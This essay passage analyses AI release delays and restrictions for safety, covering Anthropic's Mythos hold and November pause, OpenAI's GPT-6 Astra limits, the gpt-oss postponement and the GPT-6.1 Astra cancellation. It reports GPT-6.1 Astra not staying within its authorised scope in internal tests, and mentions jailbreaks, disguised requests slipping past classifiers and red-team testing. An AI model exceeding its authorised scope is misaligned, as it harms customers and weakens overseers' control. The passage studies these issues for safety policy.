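How much protection the layers add depends on whether they fail on the same requests. Suppose each of three layers lets through 20% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% get past all three. But a disguise that gets a request past one classifier may well get it past the next. If a request that has passed the first layer has a 50% chance of passing each of the others, 5% get through, about six times as many. Testers therefore need to attack the whole system as well as each layer.

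The precaution may have delayed the release only a little. Anthropic had published research on constitutional classifiers in early 2025, months before the launch, so it didn't have to invent them after seeing the test results. A developer that starts building safeguards only when a model fails a test would have to delay the release until they were ready.

Customers got nearly all of the model's benefits at once, but strict filters impose a cost for as long as the model is in use. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei said biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's biological safeguards are, and that rivals sometimes use this to win customers. In the invented example, blocking 2% of legitimate use costs $400,000 a week, so 50 weeks of blocking would cost as much as one week of delay. The overall cost is low, but biologists would bear most of it.

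Kaplan told TIME that if Anthropic could constrain itself without losing money, other companies might adopt similar practices. A launch with stronger safeguards is more likely to have that effect than a long delay, because the developer can start selling the model straight away.

### The four-month hold on Claude Mythos

Anthropic had Mythos-class models from February 2026 but did not release them to the public until June, once it had better protections against their use for hacking. In the meantime, it gave access only to a few partners in cyber defence. Constantin reports that Amodei gave these dates in an October post on X, replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had questioned what kind of company Anthropic is.

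Anthropic held back Mythos for four months to give defenders a head start. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese news report, relates Amodei's argument that this gave many companies time to prepare for AI with strong hacking skills. Epoch AI recorded a surge in disclosed software flaws in June, which is consistent with his argument but doesn't show how many flaws the companies would have fixed anyway.

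Each extra month of a head start helps less than the one before. Suppose the partners fix 15% of the remaining serious flaws each month. After four months they have fixed 48% of the original total, and a fifth month would add only about 8 percentage points. Everyone without access still loses about the same amount each month, so the hold becomes harder to justify.

The head start also ends when attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had comparable models of its own. A hold until then would have given defenders more time, but extending it further would have protected few people.

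Limited release also leaves some risk, because outsiders could get in through any partner's account. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, says an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it in April.

When the hold ended, Anthropic relied on stronger safeguards instead. It released Fable 5, the version with safeguards, to the public, but considered Mythos 5, the version without them, too great a cyber risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* warns that Fable could also pose national security risks if users can easily jailbreak its safeguards. The four-month hold was therefore only as useful as the safeguards Anthropic built and the flaws its partners fixed in that time.

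### What the hold cost Anthropic

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is plausible, since four months is longer than any model has led Epoch AI's index since early 2024. But Anthropic could use Mythos in its own research during the hold, so it may have lost more of its lead in the market than in research.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the decisions Amodei listed, including the Mythos delay, cost Anthropic a lot. He doesn't consider any of them a nefarious scheme, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced the company to decide as it did, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see.

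If Anthropic initially lacked the servers to offer Mythos to everyone, the safety hold delayed its release by less than the dates suggest. Suppose a company finishes a model in February but won't have enough servers to offer it to everyone until May. If it holds the model until June for safety, customers wait four months, but the safety hold accounts for only one of those months. Nothing public shows whether Anthropic had such a shortage.

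### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI dealt with a similar danger by restricting some of a model's functions. On 1 September 2026, it concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks. Two days later, it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations and promised paying ChatGPT users access within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full cyber capabilities.

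Most customers therefore kept nearly all the benefit. Security researchers outside the selected group lost the most, and some would have used the model to fix flaws. The remaining risk is that someone tricks the public version into doing what it should refuse, or gets hold of a tester's account.

The rollout began 27 days after OpenAI's first warning, on 7 August. Mythos took about four months, but the two periods start at different points. Amodei counted from when Anthropic first had its models, while the 27 days start when OpenAI said it couldn't rule out the Critical level. OpenAI may have had some version of Astra for weeks by then.

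Sam Altman presented the extra precautions as keeping an old promise to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". A few days earlier, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that this difference could put the two companies on different release timelines. Two developers with similarly dangerous models can reasonably respond differently if one has better safeguards, but each also has a commercial incentive to judge its own safeguards favorably.

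### Postponing an open-weight model

Stronger safeguards and limited release barely work for a model whose weights anyone can download. Users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, or run it without the classifiers on the developer's servers. If the developer shares the weights with only a few partners, any one of them can leak the weights to the public. The developer can offer the model as an online service first, but it has to be confident that the model is safe before publishing the weights.

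OpenAI was in this position with gpt-oss, the open-weight model it postponed in July 2025. When Altman announced the delay on 11 July, he wrote that the company had planned to launch the model the following week. OpenAI released it on 5 August, 18 to 22 days late, depending on which weekday it had planned to launch. This count excludes an earlier postponement in June, which Altman attributed to an unexpected research result.

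OpenAI retrained a copy of its open-weight model to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking, and reported that the copy still fell short of its "High" risk level. This is a good test because it imitates what a skilled attacker would do with the downloaded weights. If the copy had reached the High level, delay alone would not have made the weights safer, and OpenAI would have had to change the training or keep the weights private.

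Nobody benefited from the model during the three-week delay, although people could use other open-weight models. The delay also prevented any harm the model would have caused in that time, but its main value was the chance to find a fault before release, because OpenAI could never have recalled the model afterward.

### Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October because of safety concerns raised by its researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

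This was a fault in the model's own behaviour. Classifiers that catch malicious users would not have fixed it, because the model might exceed its instructions while working for an honest customer. A limited release would have led to fewer incidents, but it would still have put the selected customers at risk, along with anyone whose systems the model could reach.

Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old. thezvi's *AI #196* mentions that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and a related model, Sol 6.2, by late November. Even if OpenAI had planned to launch 6.1 on 1 October, customers waited at most about eight weeks longer for a newer Astra. If 6.2 included most of 6.1's improvements, they lost only the difference between versions 6 and 6.1 during that time.

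Cancelling makes sense when the next model is close. Suppose repairing the current model would take six weeks and the next model is due in eight. Customers would have the repaired model for two weeks before the next one was due. If its improvements are worth $20 million a week to them, they gain $40 million. But suppose the repair also takes staff away from the next model and delays it by three weeks. If that model would be worth $20 million a week more than the current one, the delay loses customers $60 million, so cancelling is better by $20 million.

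The developer still has to find out what caused the fault. If it trains the successor in the same way, the behaviour may return, so testers who know about it should look for it first.

### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

Amodei disclosed another hold in his essay of 30 November 2026. In a passage that Johnson quotes, he wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company had found the classifiers "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". It had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

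The essay separately announced the postponement of pretraining described in the last section, and Johnson was not the only reporter to conflate the two. Nolan (2026) is headlined *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, but the article reports that Anthropic pushed back training. A CNN report carried by Scripps News distinguishes the release delay from the training delay.

| | Release pause | Pretraining postponement |
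|---|---|---|
| What has to wait | Launches of new frontier models | The first stage of training the next model |
| Reason | Misuse classifiers are not good enough | Better protection of the weights, better alignment |
| Stated length | None | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Who waits first | Customers | Anthropic's researchers |

The six weeks apply to the pretraining decision, and Anthropic has not said that improving its classifiers will take that long. Amodei described the pretraining decision as proactive, with no particular incident behind it, whereas the release pause responds to a specific shortcoming.

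The pause does not seem to have covered every launch that autumn. Tech Trenches dates the release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to 9 November, three weeks before the essay. Anthropic either began the pause after that date or applied it only to other models. In August, the company had said its planned safeguards made a pause unnecessary. It may have been right about the models it had then, since classifiers that are good enough for one model can be inadequate for a more capable one.

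A pause like this needs a written condition for ending it. Without one, staff can't tell how close they are to meeting it, and managers can lower the standard when the wait becomes expensive. For example, the developer could require that 60 new attempts by red-teamers to get past the classifiers all fail. If they do, the share of similar attempts that would succeed is probably below 5%, by the same rule as for the expert's sample in the last section. The attempts have to be new, because staff may have tuned the classifiers to stop the old ones.

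### Which delays can be measured

For most of these cases the planned release date isn't public, so outsiders can't calculate the release delay.

| Case | Planned release date | What the known dates show |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Not public | Possibly no delay |
| Claude Mythos | Not public | About four months from first having the models to general release |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not public | 27 days from "cannot rule out" to the start of the rollout |
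| OpenAI's open-weight model | Week of 14 July 2025 | 18 to 22 days late |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | October 2026, exact day not public | Cancelled, with a newer version out by late November |
| Anthropic's paused models | Not public | On hold on 30 November 2026 |

The open-weight model is the only case with both a planned release week and an actual release, though the planned week comes from OpenAI's chief executive. For Mythos, the delay was probably shorter than four months, because Anthropic would have needed time for ordinary testing and launch preparation anyway. If that had taken four weeks, the delay would have been about three months.

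### Doubts about self-reported delays

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify Anthropic's postponement of pretraining. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training starts, and Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. The objection applies even more to the release pause, for which Anthropic has given no start or end date. A company could describe an ordinary delay, such as a late data centre, as a safety measure.

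There is some independent evidence for the pretraining delay. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month to protect the model's weights. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so the blogger accepts that Anthropic changed its schedule in some way. But this evidence doesn't confirm the exact dates or cover the release pause.

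Companies may also benefit from announcing delays. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on the day of the essay, according to Nolan, and closed 15.9% higher, according to the Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its indexes, so it's impossible to tell how much of the rise was due to the essay. The rise is weak evidence that investors like delays, and it isn't evidence that delays are harmless to customers.

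In the essay, Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He also writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". thezvi considers that conclusive. He supports independent audits of companies' risk reports. But he worries that a company could meet such a requirement only on paper, and that tests before release may have no consequences.

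Embedded evaluators could check claims about delays if developers shared their release schedules. Before testing begins, the developer could tell the evaluators its planned launch date and when it expects the servers, the product and the documentation to be ready. It would then log every change and the reason for it. After the release, when the dates are no longer commercially sensitive, the evaluators would publish them.

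The date everything else was ready matters more than the planned launch date, because a company could set an unrealistically early launch date to exaggerate how long it held the model back for safety. Suppose a developer plans to launch on 1 March, has its servers ready on 15 March and releases the model on 12 April. The launch is 42 days late, but the servers account for the first 14 days, so the safety work delayed the release by 28 days.
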